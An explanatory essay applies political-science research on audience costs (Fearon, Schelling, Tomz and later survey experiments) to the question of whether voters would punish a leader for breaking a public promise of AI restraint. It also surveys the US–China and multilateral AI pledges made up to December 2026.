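# Audience Costs and Promises of AI Restraint: Would Voters Punish a Leader Who Broke One?

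## Audience costs and promises of AI restraint

An audience cost is the domestic political penalty a leader faces for breaking a public commitment. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why governments believe each other's threats in a crisis, and some have since applied it to promises of restraint, including promises about artificial intelligence. Suppose a president promises on television that the country will not build an AI system able to find and disable another state's nuclear forces. Two years later, advisers report that the system has become feasible, that no rival is close to having one, and that building it would put the country far ahead of everyone else, perhaps permanently. The president must decide whether to give up that lead or break the promise and risk punishment by voters. It is far from obvious how severe that punishment would be.

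An audience cost is the disapproval a leader incurs for breaking a promise, apart from any disapproval of the policy itself. If two presidents build the same system, one after promising not to and the other after promising nothing, the audience cost is the extra disapproval of the president who made the promise. Such a cost can exist without deterring a leader. If voters like the new system well enough, the president who broke the promise may lose a few points for doing so and still end up more popular than before.

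A promise of AI restraint is a government's public commitment not to develop, deploy or exploit some AI capability. Defection means breaking such a promise, openly or in secret. A rival has reason to discount even a president's sincere promise now if the president will gain by breaking it once the capability is feasible. This is a commitment problem, and an audience cost might ease it by making defection less attractive. The political scientist James Fearon built the model that shows when it would.

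A president might be tempted to break a promise of restraint by the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. Researchers dispute whether AI could give anyone such a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks among those who have argued that sole possession of very powerful AI might provide it by undermining nuclear deterrence. The study also cites several sceptics and finds it far from clear that such an advantage is possible. The leading state would have to be confident that its rivals could no longer retaliate with unacceptable force, and a rival that could still land a handful of warheads might be able to deter it. Rapid progress in AI does not settle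 the question, because much of the doubt is about missiles and submarines.

Foreign governments may still act on the fear. Patell and Guest worry that a state might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, if it expected the United States to use a lead in AI to threaten its survival. That is why a promise of restraint could be worth making, and why it matters whether foreign governments would believe it.

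### Safety promises and reassurance promises

Governments can promise restraint for two different reasons. A safety promise protects people, including the leader's own voters, from dangerous systems. For example, a government might promise not to deploy a model until outside testers have confirmed that its operators can shut it down. A reassurance promise is meant to convince a rival state that nobody will attack or dominate it. The president's promise about nuclear forces is a reassurance promise.

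Voters have a direct stake in a safety promise. If the government deploys the untested model and something goes badly wrong, voters will be among those harmed, and they can be angry about that even if they have no strong views about honesty in public life. Breaking a reassurance promise harms foreigners first, and the leader's own voters may well benefit from a richer country and a weaker adversary. For this reason, Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly where the United States seemed to benefit. This is their judgement, not a finding, and survey experiments can test it.

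Voters can have a stake in reassuring a rival, because a frightened rival may start a war. Patell and Guest defend restraint on this ground, arguing that it would serve American interests by making a preventive attack less likely. But the stake is largest while the rival can still strike. Once a state holds a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals by definition can no longer do much to it, so voters' selfish reason for insisting on the promise fades at about the time the leader has most to gain by breaking it.

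Some promises, such as a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, protect a country's own citizens from machine error and also give a rival some assurance against an accidental attack.

### What governments had promised by December 2026

Voters can punish a broken promise only if they know what the leader ruled out and can find out that it happened anyway. Most pledges that governments had made by December 2026 fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

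The oldest of these pledges, and one of the clearest, dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers one kind of weapon and one decision, which makes it more specific than most later pledges. But the two leaders set up no inspections, and ordinary citizens cannot see what part software plays in a nuclear command system. Biden also left office two months later. An audience cost falls on the leader who made the promise, and it is unclear why voters would punish a successor for breaking it.

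The next pledge came during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the United States and China agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails". Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, counted this among the summit's few concrete results, but found it unclear how the two countries would work together given their mutual distrust and different views of the threats. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) described an agreement to establish shared guardrails for advanced models. According to Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement to start discussions or mechanisms to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On that reading, neither government promised to restrain itself. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared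 the official readouts and concluded that the two governments also meant different things by the stability they both claimed.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a first AI dialogue between the two countries in September. Voters could check whether the talks took place, but little else. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader could be caught breaking this promise because people could check whether the channel exists, but the promise doesn't limit what either government builds. During the same visit, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). If a leader rejects limits in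 public, voters have very little to hold against him later.

Trump and Xi went somewhat further in Shenzhen in November 2026. The public account of their agreement comes largely from an interview Bessent gave on his return, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, since it leaves out every strike that a government chooses not to call major. Bessent did not define human involvement either, and a soldier who approves a machine's list of targets at a glance is involved in some sense. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would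 work. If either government broke the agreement, the evidence would be in classified records of who did what, and when.

Other governments made their pledges in larger groups. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers asked companies in September to submit to mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. A voter in Oslo or Singapore could hardly accuse a prime minister of breaking this pledge, because it mostly lists what the signers want others to do, or want everyone to do together.

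The Paris Call of November 2026 looks more like a promise. Emmanuel Macron's office, the Élysée, published it on 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* named six signatory countries and noted that others could still sign. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China is on the list.

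Some of the promises in the Paris Call are specific enough that a journalist could check within a year or two whether they had been kept. The signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The clauses that come closest to restraint are much looser. Developers will support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company that turned evaluators away could reply that the risk did not warrant them. The signers also promise strict compliance with rigorous safety standards, but national authorities establish or recognise those standards, so a government could relax them without breaking its promise. The firmest clause obliges developers to build mechanisms for shutting their models down, even during training and internal use, but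 it applies to companies, whose chief executives are not elected. The text contains no deadlines, and no signer promised to forgo any particular capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported the view of the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacks teeth, which the wording seems to support.

Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact was still a proposal in early December. The British prime minister told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on that principle. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four guardrails: AI should do what people want, with humans able to tell when it is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should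 be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. These guardrails describe outcomes Burnham wants, but do not yet rule out any action by a British government. A voter could fault Burnham for failing to put AI on the G20 agenda or to set up the Cabinet committee on AI that he also announced on 30 November. But a breach of the central principle might become visible only after humans had lost control of something, and a prime minister could then plausibly blame a foreign company.

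Almost everything in this record is a safety promise or an agreement to talk about safety. The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding offer some reassurance, but both concern who gives the order, and a state could fully comply with them and still use AI to overwhelm its rivals. The nearest thing to a general reassurance promise long predates modern AI. Patell and Guest point out that the United States has pledged in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué to respect other countries' sovereignty. They suggest that developers could write the same principle into the documents that define how American AI models should behave.

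No leader in any of these documents promised to forgo a decisive AI lead. One may have done so in a less prominent speech, but the United States and China, which have the most to give up, have both aimed to lead. Bessent said in the same interview that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Wang recounts that the Chinese state set a goal in 2017 of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and has since made AI part of its national security plans. The president in the opening case therefore has no real counterpart so far. Anyone who wants to know how voters would react has to reason from other kinds of promises, such as threats of force, pledges to stay out of wars and arms commitments.

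### From the promise to the rival's belief

An audience cost can hold a leader to a promise of AI restraint only if several things happen in order. First, the leader must make the promise in public, in terms specific enough that some later action would count as breaking it.

Somebody must then detect the defection. According to Patell and Guest, before a foreign government could be sure that the United States had built nothing threatening, it would have to confirm that the AI systems it can see lack the dangerous capability, or would refuse to use it, and that no other systems are hidden. Ruling out hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the whole country. Voters have no intelligence service and depend on leaks, journalists and opposition politicians. They may also not recognize a defection when they see it, because companies build the most advanced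 systems and a government can buy what it promised not to make. The US government has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards for military uses of AI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

Voters who learn of the defection must be more angry about the broken promise than pleased with the result. Their disapproval must then threaten the leader with loss of office. A president in a final term has less to fear from it than one who faces an election soon. In China, this threat hardly exists in the same form. Wang writes that citizens may complain about AI online within limits, but that the state has dismantled the independent groups that could turn complaints into pressure. American voters might therefore punish their president for defecting from a US–China agreement, while Xi would face no comparable threat at the polls.

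Finally, the rival has to believe all of this in advance. If voters would punish a defection but the rival does not expect them to, the prospect of punishment may still restrain the leader, who knows the voters better. But it will not calm the rival, who may arm or attack anyway, so a reassurance promise fails even if the leader would have kept it. The rival's belief matters less for a safety promise, which protects the public whether or not a foreign government believes it, unless that government's own restraint depends on believing it.

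## How expected punishment makes a promise believable

A rival has more reason to believe a promise of restraint if the leader would visibly lose by breaking it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why negotiators sometimes gain by arranging such losses for themselves. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

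Governments can use public opinion to bind themselves in a similar way. Schelling observed that national representatives often prepare for negotiations by making public statements that stir up voters against any concession. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled thinking of the idea as a graduate student and then seeing it constantly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The tactic requires publicity and a third party who will not let the negotiator off. The house seller's bet might not meet the second requirement, because the seller could offer the other bettor a modest sum to cancel it.

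This last weakness is serious for a promise of AI restraint. When a president promises not to build a system that could disable a rival's nuclear forces, voters are in the position of the other bettor, but they don't collect $5,000 for enforcing the promise and may gain more by letting the president off.

Schelling thought that promises could be very hard to make convincing. A kidnapper may want to release his victim, and the victim would swear to keep quiet, but once free the victim has a strong reason to go to the police. To make the promise believable, a desperate victim could do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could reveal it if the victim talked. A leader who stakes an election on a promise gives the rival a similar but milder assurance, though the rival has to rely on the leader's own voters to carry out the punishment.

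### Fearon's model of a crisis

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which a leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, a penalty from public opinion that grows the longer the crisis lasts. Two leaders want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each can attack, back down or escalate, which includes keeping the confrontation going. If either attacks, there is a war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize. Each leader knows how damaging war would be for his own side but can only guess how damaging it would be for the other.

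*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) restates the model in a form that makes a small example easy to work out. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each leader and the cost of backing down rises by 1 every week. War would cost a resolved leader 4 and a bluffer 20. At the start, each leader thinks there is an even chance that the other is bluffing.

A bluffer never wants to fight, so he or she stays in the crisis only in the hope that the other leader is also bluffing and will quit first. For this behavior to be stable, bluffers must quit at a particular rate. If they quit faster, every bluffer would wait for the others to quit, and if they quit more slowly, waiting would not be worthwhile. With these numbers, the chance that a given leader has quit by week *t* is *t*/(10 + *t*).

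| Week | Cost of backing down | Chance that a given leader has quit | Chance that a leader who is still in is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 17% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% |

A bluffer who plans to hold out until week 5 has a one-in-three chance of winning 10 and a two-in-three chance of losing 5. That averages to zero, which is what the bluffer would get by conceding on the first day. By week 10 all the bluffers have conceded, because nobody who remains will give way.

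The resolved leader never backs down, because holding out until week 10 and then attacking gives an even chance of winning 10 or losing 4, for an average gain of 3. After week 4, the leader would lose more by backing down than by fighting anyway. A rival who sees a leader persist can therefore be more confident that the leader is resolved, but only because persisting is risky for a bluffer. If voters did not care, a bluffer could wait just as long without losing anything.

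The audience cost can also push two leaders into a war that either would have done better to avoid by conceding on the first day. This happens when both are resolved, which is the case one time in four. By the time each learns that the other is resolved, both have said too much in public to back down.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. In a variation on the example, both leaders are known bluffers and war would cost each of them 20, but one leader's audience cost rises by 2 a week and the other's by 1. The first leader will prefer war to retreat after week 10, and the second only after week 20. The second leader foresees this and concedes immediately, so the first takes the prize without incurring any audience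 cost.

Özyurt disputes that a harsher audience always helps. In his model, some leaders are committed for reasons unrelated to the cost of war, such as a belief that domestic politicians would never ratify a retreat. Suppose each leader has an 80% chance of being committed for such a reason, with the other numbers as in the last example. The leader with the harsher audience now concedes on the first day one time in ten, while the other never does. Waiting hurts that leader more, so if he is bluffing, he will wait only if a bluffing opponent is likely to drop out soon. An opponent who stays in therefore soon looks committed. Fearon's result still holds when the prize is large relative to the cost of war and few leaders are committed from the start.

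In this model, the expected punishment for backing down grows during a crisis because every week of confrontation draws more attention to what the leader has said. A promise of restraint does not build attention this way. If a president quietly spends six years keeping a promise not to build something, voters may forget the promise, so the punishment for breaking it could shrink over time.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

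In 1997, Fearon distinguished two ways a signal can be costly. Tying hands means making a commitment, such as a public threat, that harms the sender only if they break it. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever happens later. At the start of the crisis, the resolved leader from the example could either stake 5 on a public threat or spend 5 on a mobilisation that does not improve the odds in a war.

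| Outcome | No signal | Tied hands | Sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival gives way | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Leader backs down | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Leader fights | −4 | −4 | −9 |

With no signal, this leader would rather back down than fight. Tying hands reverses that preference, because the leader would now lose 5 by backing down and still lose 4 by fighting. The sunk cost doesn't change the preference, because the leader has lost the same 5 either way. Sunk costs can still persuade a rival, but only by showing how much the leader values the prize. A leader who valued it at 3 would not give up 5 to get it. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war.

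A televised promise not to build an AI system is an attempt to tie hands. The president loses nothing by making it if the government never builds the system. Tearing down a data centre that could have trained the system is a sunk cost, which a president bears whether honest or not. Honest leaders should therefore prefer the televised promise, provided that somebody would punish them for breaking it.

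### Why voters would punish

Fearon argued that a leader who makes a threat "engages the national honor", so voters who see the leader retreat think the country's reputation has suffered and withdraw their support. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a summary of survey research written by one of the researchers, argues instead that voters care more about whether the leader seems competent than about the country's reputation.

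Even if voters care about national honour, they may not agree that breaking a promise of restraint damages it. Other states will trust the country less afterwards, but they will not see it as weak. Voters who mainly want other states to fear the country therefore have no reason to object, while those who want it to be trusted will object more or less strongly depending on how much it will need trust later. Schelling pointed out that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would need future agreements far less, so its citizens would have less reason to mind the loss of trust.

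Voters also have reason to punish a leader who seems incompetent. Alastair Smith argued in 1998 that voters learn something about a leader's competence from a failed bluff. They cannot directly observe how well a president judges foreign governments, but they can see that this one made a threat, failed to move the other side and had to retreat. Voters who dismiss such a president may not care about consistency and may simply want somebody better at the job.

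A broken promise of restraint is much weaker evidence of incompetence. If the president builds the forbidden system and it works, voters may conclude that the president saw an opportunity and took it or, at worst, that the promise was short-sighted. If the system fails and people are hurt, the president looks incompetent as well as dishonest. Smith's argument therefore gives voters some reason to punish a broken safety promise, but only after an accident, and very little reason to punish a broken reassurance promise if breaking it makes the country stronger.

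Voters might also punish a leader to influence how future leaders behave, even if they do not much mind what the present one did. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, asked what re-election rule would best serve a citizen who cared only about outcomes. In their model, the leader of one country, Home, can keep the status quo or demand more of a disputed resource from another country, Foreign. If the leader makes a demand, Foreign offers a settlement or goes to war, and the leader accepts the offer or fights. The leader knows more than anyone else about Home's chances in a war, and may suffer less from the fighting than ordinary citizens do. The citizen decides in advance how likely the leader is to be re-elected after each possible outcome of the crisis.

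Suppose Home starts with half the resource, and its leader values office as much as the whole resource and feels half of a citizen's cost of war. If war costs each country a tenth of the resource, one best rule under their formulas gives a leader who kept the status quo a 100% chance of re-election, one who made a demand and then settled an 80% chance, and one who fought a 75% chance. If war costs each country three-tenths of the resource, the chances become 100%, 60% and 65%.

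In both cases a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down does worse than one who never started it. Ashworth and Ramsay found that this holds in general. Without that penalty, leaders with poor prospects in a war would make demands just to collect a generous settlement, and Foreign, expecting this, would stop making generous offers. Backing down is worse for the leader than fighting only when war is costly enough. In that case the threat of losing office makes the leader bargain harder, and there is no war.

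This partly answers an objection from the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who asked why sensible voters would punish a leader caught bluffing, since bluffing is sometimes a good idea. In Ashworth and Ramsay's model, citizens benefit from some demands that end in retreat, but they still penalise retreat because the prospect of a penalty changes how everyone behaves beforehand.

Voters could in principle adopt a similar rule for restraint. If they reliably dismissed any president who broke a reassurance promise, rivals could trust the next such promise and would have less reason to arm or attack. This is the best of the three reasons for punishing a broken promise of restraint, because it applies even if voters have no objection to the new system and think its builder very capable. But the citizen in the model fixes the rule before the crisis and never reconsiders it. The model's leaders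 are also equally able, so the citizen loses nothing by replacing one. Real voters would have to dismiss a president who had just won their country an enormous advantage, in order to make future promises believable when the country might never need to make them.

### Audiences without elections

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that audience costs do not depend on elections. If they did, they could hold only the American leader to an agreement between the United States and China. Ashworth and Ramsay cite Weeks among those who have complicated Fearon's claim about democracies. She wrote that for an audience cost to work, some domestic group must have the means and the incentive to act together against the leader. The group must also think that making a threat and backing down is worse than never making one, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader could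 be punished at home.

Senior officials can meet these conditions as well as voters can. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to discover the plot, and the top officials had little to fear from the change, since nearly all of them kept their posts. Stalin and Saddam Hussein, by contrast, controlled the security services themselves and could find and destroy potential opponents. Weeks expected such "personalist" dictators to have trouble making believable threats, along with leaders of new or unstable regimes, whose vulnerability outsiders find hard to judge.

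She tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by looking at how often the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action of its own. Targets should resist less often when they believe the other side is serious. After she adjusted for factors such as military power, geography and alliances, the estimated chance of resistance was about 27% when the challenger was either an established democracy or a single-party state. It was around 37% for military regimes, though that difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion, and 48% for personalist regimes. These figures support her argument only indirectly, because they measure how targets behaved, not whether anybody punished a leader.

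By Weeks's criteria, whether Xi Jinping would be punished for breaking a promise depends less on Chinese public opinion than on whether senior party officials could act together against him, and on whether Washington could see that they could. It also depends on whether those officials would want to punish him. Weeks saw no reason for autocratic elites to be more forgiving of an empty threat than voters are, but her argument and data are about threats rather than promises. Officials who have spent years trying to overtake the United States in AI might be relieved if Xi broke a promise of restraint.

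### Signalling restraint instead of resolve

A leader who makes a threat wants the other side to believe that their interests conflict sharply enough to fight over, whereas a leader who promises reassurance wants it to believe that their interests are compatible. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is generally harder, and several of his reasons apply especially strongly to AI.

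One reason is that power changes over time. A state that is growing stronger will often cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because it does not want others to unite against it. American observers struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s because its good behaviour was equally consistent with peaceful aims and with waiting until it was stronger. Rising power also makes a state's threats more believable, because the state will become more able to carry them out. Yoder does not discuss AI, but a country close to a decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case of a rising power. A rival could learn very little from that country's restraint before it gained the lead about what it would do afterwards.

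Honest leaders also give up more when they reassure than when they threaten. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by promising to, and can make the promise as strong as possible. But a leader who intends no harm may still become less safe by disarming, because other states could take advantage. The political scientist Andrew Kydd suggested that leaders could commit themselves to restraint by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology. Yoder replies that this would also restrain them in dealing with hostile third countries. Similarly, a president who gives up a type of AI system to reassure China would have to face Russia without it.

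The purpose of an action is also often ambiguous. Yoder's example is China's behaviour in the South China Sea, where China might be after natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national pride. The United States cares far more about some of these goals than others, and China has an incentive to name the least alarming one. A government that builds an enormous computing centre could likewise say, perhaps truthfully, that it is for medical research.

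Yoder doubts that audience costs would help much. He shares Patell and Guest's suspicion that voters would not punish a broken promise to an adversary, at least where the public is hawkish, and he reads the survey experiments as showing that the penalty for broken assurances is weaker than the penalty for empty threats, or absent. He also repeats a point from Fearon's 1997 article that tying hands works better in a short crisis than in a long relationship, because leaders and circumstances change. Reassurance about AI would have to last through several changes of government.

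Allies might punish a broken promise when voters would not, since a government that deceives its adversary may also deceive its friends. This threat can restrain a leader only if the allies disapprove of the broken promise, matter to the leader and could turn to another partner. But many American allies depend on the United States for protection and might be glad to see it pull ahead in AI.

Yoder concludes that reassurance is difficult but not impossible. He infers from the methods other scholars have proposed that costless ways of reassuring a rival are rare, and he acknowledges that how often states use each kind of signal is an empirical question. His arguments also apply less to safety promises, in which voters have their own stake.

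### Costly signals in AI policy

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI policy. It divides costly signals into four types: tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs. Its examples of tying hands are national policy statements on AI, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. Its examples of sunk costs are licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs fall due later, for example when a government accepts continuing verification of its AI systems or has to account for the use of chips in data centres. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them, for instance by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

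The three examples under tying hands look much weaker than the threats in Fearon's model, partly because few voters follow votes in international bodies. Companies can also make a president's promise worthless, even if the president has staked an election on it. CSET points out that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and may have interests that conflict with those of their own country.

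Chip accounting and continuing verification depend less on public anger. A government that submits to them spends money and effort and gives up secrecy whether or not its voters are paying attention, and a rival can watch for itself instead of guessing how an election would go. Schelling similarly recommended that when nobody can see whether a promise is being kept, countries bargain over something visible instead. Two countries that wanted to keep an island out of military use, he wrote, might have to destroy the usefulness of the island itself. An equivalent for AI would be to limit or dismantle the computing hardware that a forbidden system would need, though the owner would also lose every peaceful use of the same machines.

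## Experiments on leaders who abandon threats

Fearon's model assumes that voters punish a leader who makes a threat and then does nothing. Nobody measured that punishment directly for more than a decade after he published the model. It is hard to measure from past crises, because leaders who expect a severe penalty tend not to make empty threats. Political scientists therefore turned to vignette experiments, surveys in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a story and researchers compare their answers. Most of these experiments test threats rather than promises of restraint, but they are the best available measure of how much voters mind a leader breaking their word.

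### Tomz's invasion story

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. American respondents read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. The experiment randomly varied the attacker's government (a dictator or elected), its motive (power and resources or a historical feud), its military strength (strong or weak), and whether its victory would hurt American interests.

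One group then read that the president had stayed out of the conflict. Other groups read that the president had backed out, by threatening to act and then not following through. In every version the attacker took over its neighbour, so respondents who cared only about the result had no reason to rate a president who backed out lower than one who had made no threat. Every respondent said whether they approved or disapproved of how the president had handled the situation.

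Li and Chen (2018) later ran the same experiment in China and reported Tomz's American results alongside their own in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*. Among the Americans, disapproval was 16 percentage points higher for a president who made a verbal threat and backed out than for one who stayed out. Approval was 12 points lower, and the other 4 points came from people who would otherwise have been neutral.

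The gap was no larger when the president also made a show of force before backing out. It rose to 23 points if American troops had gone into action, and to 32 points if some of them had died. This fits Fearon's idea that the penalty grows as a crisis escalates, but only after fighting began. When a president loses soldiers and then gives up, voters have a second reason to be angry, so the broken threat can't account for all of the increase.

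The gap appeared whatever the details of the invasion, ranging from 16 points when American interests were at stake to 26 when they were not. Respondents probably disliked a president who ignored an important invasion even without a threat, which left less approval to lose by making a threat and breaking it. This would explain why the gap was smaller in important crises, where a broken threat ought to matter more.

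Tomz found the penalty throughout the population and especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. Most of those who disapproved said they were worried about reputation. Tomz called this evidence preliminary, and researchers have argued about it since.

### Backing out compared with going to war

A 16-point penalty might still be too small to make a president carry out a threat, because going to war could be even less popular. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, measured approval for every possible outcome of a crisis. Their October 2008 experiment presented 2,500 Americans with a scenario in which a foreign government massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border, and the president either said that the United States would stay out or promised that its military would protect the smaller country.

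| What the president did | What happened | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | The invader took over its neighbour | 35% |
| Threatened, then backed out | The invader took over its neighbour | 24% |
| Threatened, then fought | The US lost over 4,000 troops and failed | 40% |
| Threatened, then fought | The US lost over 4,000 troops and succeeded | 55% |

The most popular president was one whose threat made the foreign government withdraw without a fight, though the lead over a president who won a war was small enough to be chance. The least popular by far was one who made the threat and then backed out. A president who instead fought for a year, lost thousands of soldiers and achieved nothing did 16 points better. Fearon's model depends on something like this, since its leaders end up in wars because they have made retreat worse for themselves than fighting.

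However, the 16 points are not all due to the threat. Every president in the story who went to war had threatened to, so the experiment cannot separate respondents' dislike of a broken threat from their preference for a president who at least tried to stop the invasion. Both give a president a reason to carry out a threat. With a promise of AI restraint, they would probably conflict, because keeping the promise means doing nothing while a rival may be catching up. Voters who like a president to act might dislike the broken promise but still prefer the president who broke it.

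Trager and Vavreck also found that the penalty for abandoning a threat depends on its wording. In an earlier experiment with 10,400 people in late 2006, 40% approved of a president who stayed out. Approval was 25% if the president had said that the United States "will not tolerate" the invasion and then did nothing, and 16% if the president had specifically promised military protection. A leader can therefore raise the penalty before any fighting begins by making a more specific threat.

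Most of the AI pledges that governments had made by December 2026 resemble the vaguer threat. A leader who broke a promise to involve humans in "major military actions", for example, could expect a smaller penalty, if voters noticed at all. A leader who is unsure about keeping a promise also has a good reason to word it vaguely, and a rival could infer that doubt from the wording.

The president's party made no difference to the basic penalty for backing out, but it affected how respondents judged a war. When a Republican president fought and lost, 53% disapproved, compared with 34% for a Democrat. Trager and Vavreck suggest that voters expect Republicans to be readier to use force, so when a Democrat goes to war, they are more inclined to believe the war was necessary. They got similar results from 664 students who read about Democratic presidents with either a hawkish or a dovish reputation.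 If the same reasoning applies to AI, voters might punish a president known for caution less than an AI enthusiast for breaking a promise of restraint, because they would assume the cautious president had a good reason.

### Disputes over what the gap measures

Unlike a president who stays out of a conflict, one who backs out has both threatened to use force and failed to follow through. The political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that voters may punish either the threat or the failure. Some voters object to the gap between the president's words and deeds, and their penalty is an inconsistency cost. Others think the president should never have made the threat, and Kertzer and Brutger called their penalty a belligerence cost. They designed an experiment to separate the two costs and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about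 inconsistency.

A researcher can tell these penalties apart by adding a scenario in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. That president should be less popular than one who stays out if people dislike threats and the use of force, and more popular than one who backs out if they dislike inconsistency.

The results in Trager and Vavreck allow a rough version of this test. The president who threatened, fought and lost got 40% approval, against 35% for the one who stayed out. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that Americans on average wanted to punish the threat. The neighbour fell in both cases, and the war also killed thousands, which should have further lowered approval of the president who fought.

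Kertzer and Brutger found that voters' reasons for punishing a leader depend a good deal on who the voters are, a difference that an average can hide. According to Duck of Minerva, their work shows that liberals care less about inconsistency than conservatives do. In later research, they found that hawks worry about how inconsistency damages a country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the damage done by belligerence.

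A promise of AI restraint does not threaten anyone, so any part of Tomz's 16 points that came from voters punishing belligerence would not carry over to a leader who broke such a promise. The rest comes from a dislike of inconsistency, which is strongest among hawks, the voters who are also most likely to welcome a military lead over China.

William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis offer a different explanation in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019). They doubt that voters are defending the nation's honour, and argue that earlier vignettes failed to separate several reasons for disapproval. Nomikos described two tests in his summary for Duck of Minerva.

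In one experiment, some American respondents read the usual story about their own president backing out of a threat, while others read about the leader of a named foreign country. They disapproved of leaders who backed out, whatever their country. If Americans punish empty threats to protect America's reputation, they should not care when a foreign leader makes one. Nomikos took the result as evidence that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general.

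The result weakens the reputation theory less than it first appears to, because an American might disapprove of a foreign leader for embarrassing that leader's own country without feeling any personal loss. A general dislike of inconsistency would also be good for promises of AI restraint, because even voters who mainly want other states to fear their country might object to a broken promise.

The other test concerned competence, which Nomikos and Sambanis define as a leader's ability to achieve the outcome the audience wants or expects. The standard story gives little explanation of why the president acted, so respondents supply their own. They may imagine that a president who stayed out had a sensible reason, and that one who backed out had misjudged the enemy. To control for this, the researchers told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed.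 Nomikos and Sambanis attributed a 28% drop in approval to perceived incompetence, far more than to inconsistency.

When the advisers expected success, respondents thought less of a president who stayed out even without having made a threat, so having made one added a smaller penalty. Tomz likewise found that this added penalty was smaller when American interests were at stake.

But competence doesn't easily explain why, in the experiment by Trager and Vavreck, a president who fought and lost was 16 points more popular than one who backed out. Both failed to save the smaller country, and the one who fought also lost more than 4,000 lives. If respondents were judging leaders mainly by results, they should have rated the losing president last. They may have given some credit for effort, but they probably didn't think that fighting and losing was the more competent choice.

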